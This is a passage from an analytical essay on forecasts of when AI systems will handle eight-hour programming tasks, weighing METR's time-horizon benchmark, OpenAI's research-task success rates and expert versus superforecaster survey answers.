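The experts' forecast of 2030 would be right on the benchmark only if each doubling took about three years. The forecast in the first row may already have come true. Naam, who thinks the benchmark is badly misleading, writes that extrapolating benchmark results from a general index of AI ability gives 33 times OpenAI's real-work figure, or almost nine hours. The nine-hour figure is an estimate from other tests, not a measurement, and Naam also puts Mythos at four hours, which is higher than the institute's figure.

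Progress may be slower than the benchmark column suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for software than 2-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may overestimate future progress.

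Other evidence suggests faster progress. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending explains much of the speed-up.

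Results from ordinary work are far below 80%. OpenAI's own figures, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, show that its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is also rough, because he adjusted OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible requests. But the gap between minutes and hours is too large for such adjustments to close.

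The wording check also gives a mixed result. The panel also forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Growth from 1.5 hours at the start of the year to 3.4 hours at the end implies a doubling about every seven months. Growth from there to eight hours in mid-2030 implies a doubling only about every three years. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours for the end of 2026 and 2028 for reaching eight hours, imply a doubling about every fifteen months after 2026. The medians of two questions may not match any one person's beliefs, but it would be strange for a group to predict an abrupt slowdown at the end of 2026. More likely, many people extended the trend for the near question and gave a round number for the far one.

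In an earlier study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), many experts and superforecasters expected that by 2027 software would have reached the top of RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems take about a day. The best average score had passed the human baseline by the end of 2025. Beating an average human score is easier than succeeding on four tasks out of five, so both sets of answers could be right, and the date when software "can do a day's work" depends on the measure used.

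The question at least let respondents name any year. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises another of the panel's questions for offering only three answers: slow, moderate and rapid progress.

Self-interest probably doesn't explain much here. Some of the experts work in the AI industry and might benefit from an early date, but the superforecasters, who have less at stake, gave an earlier one. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. METR's measurements need the same scrutiny. According to Mother Jones, critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on it for access.

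On METR's benchmark, even the superforecasters' estimate of 2028 looks somewhat late. Software will probably reach eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027, though scoring problems may prevent anyone from confirming it. The experts' estimate of 2030 is a reasonable middle estimate for when a company can hand over an ordinary day's programming and expect a good result four times out of five, with several years' uncertainty on either side.
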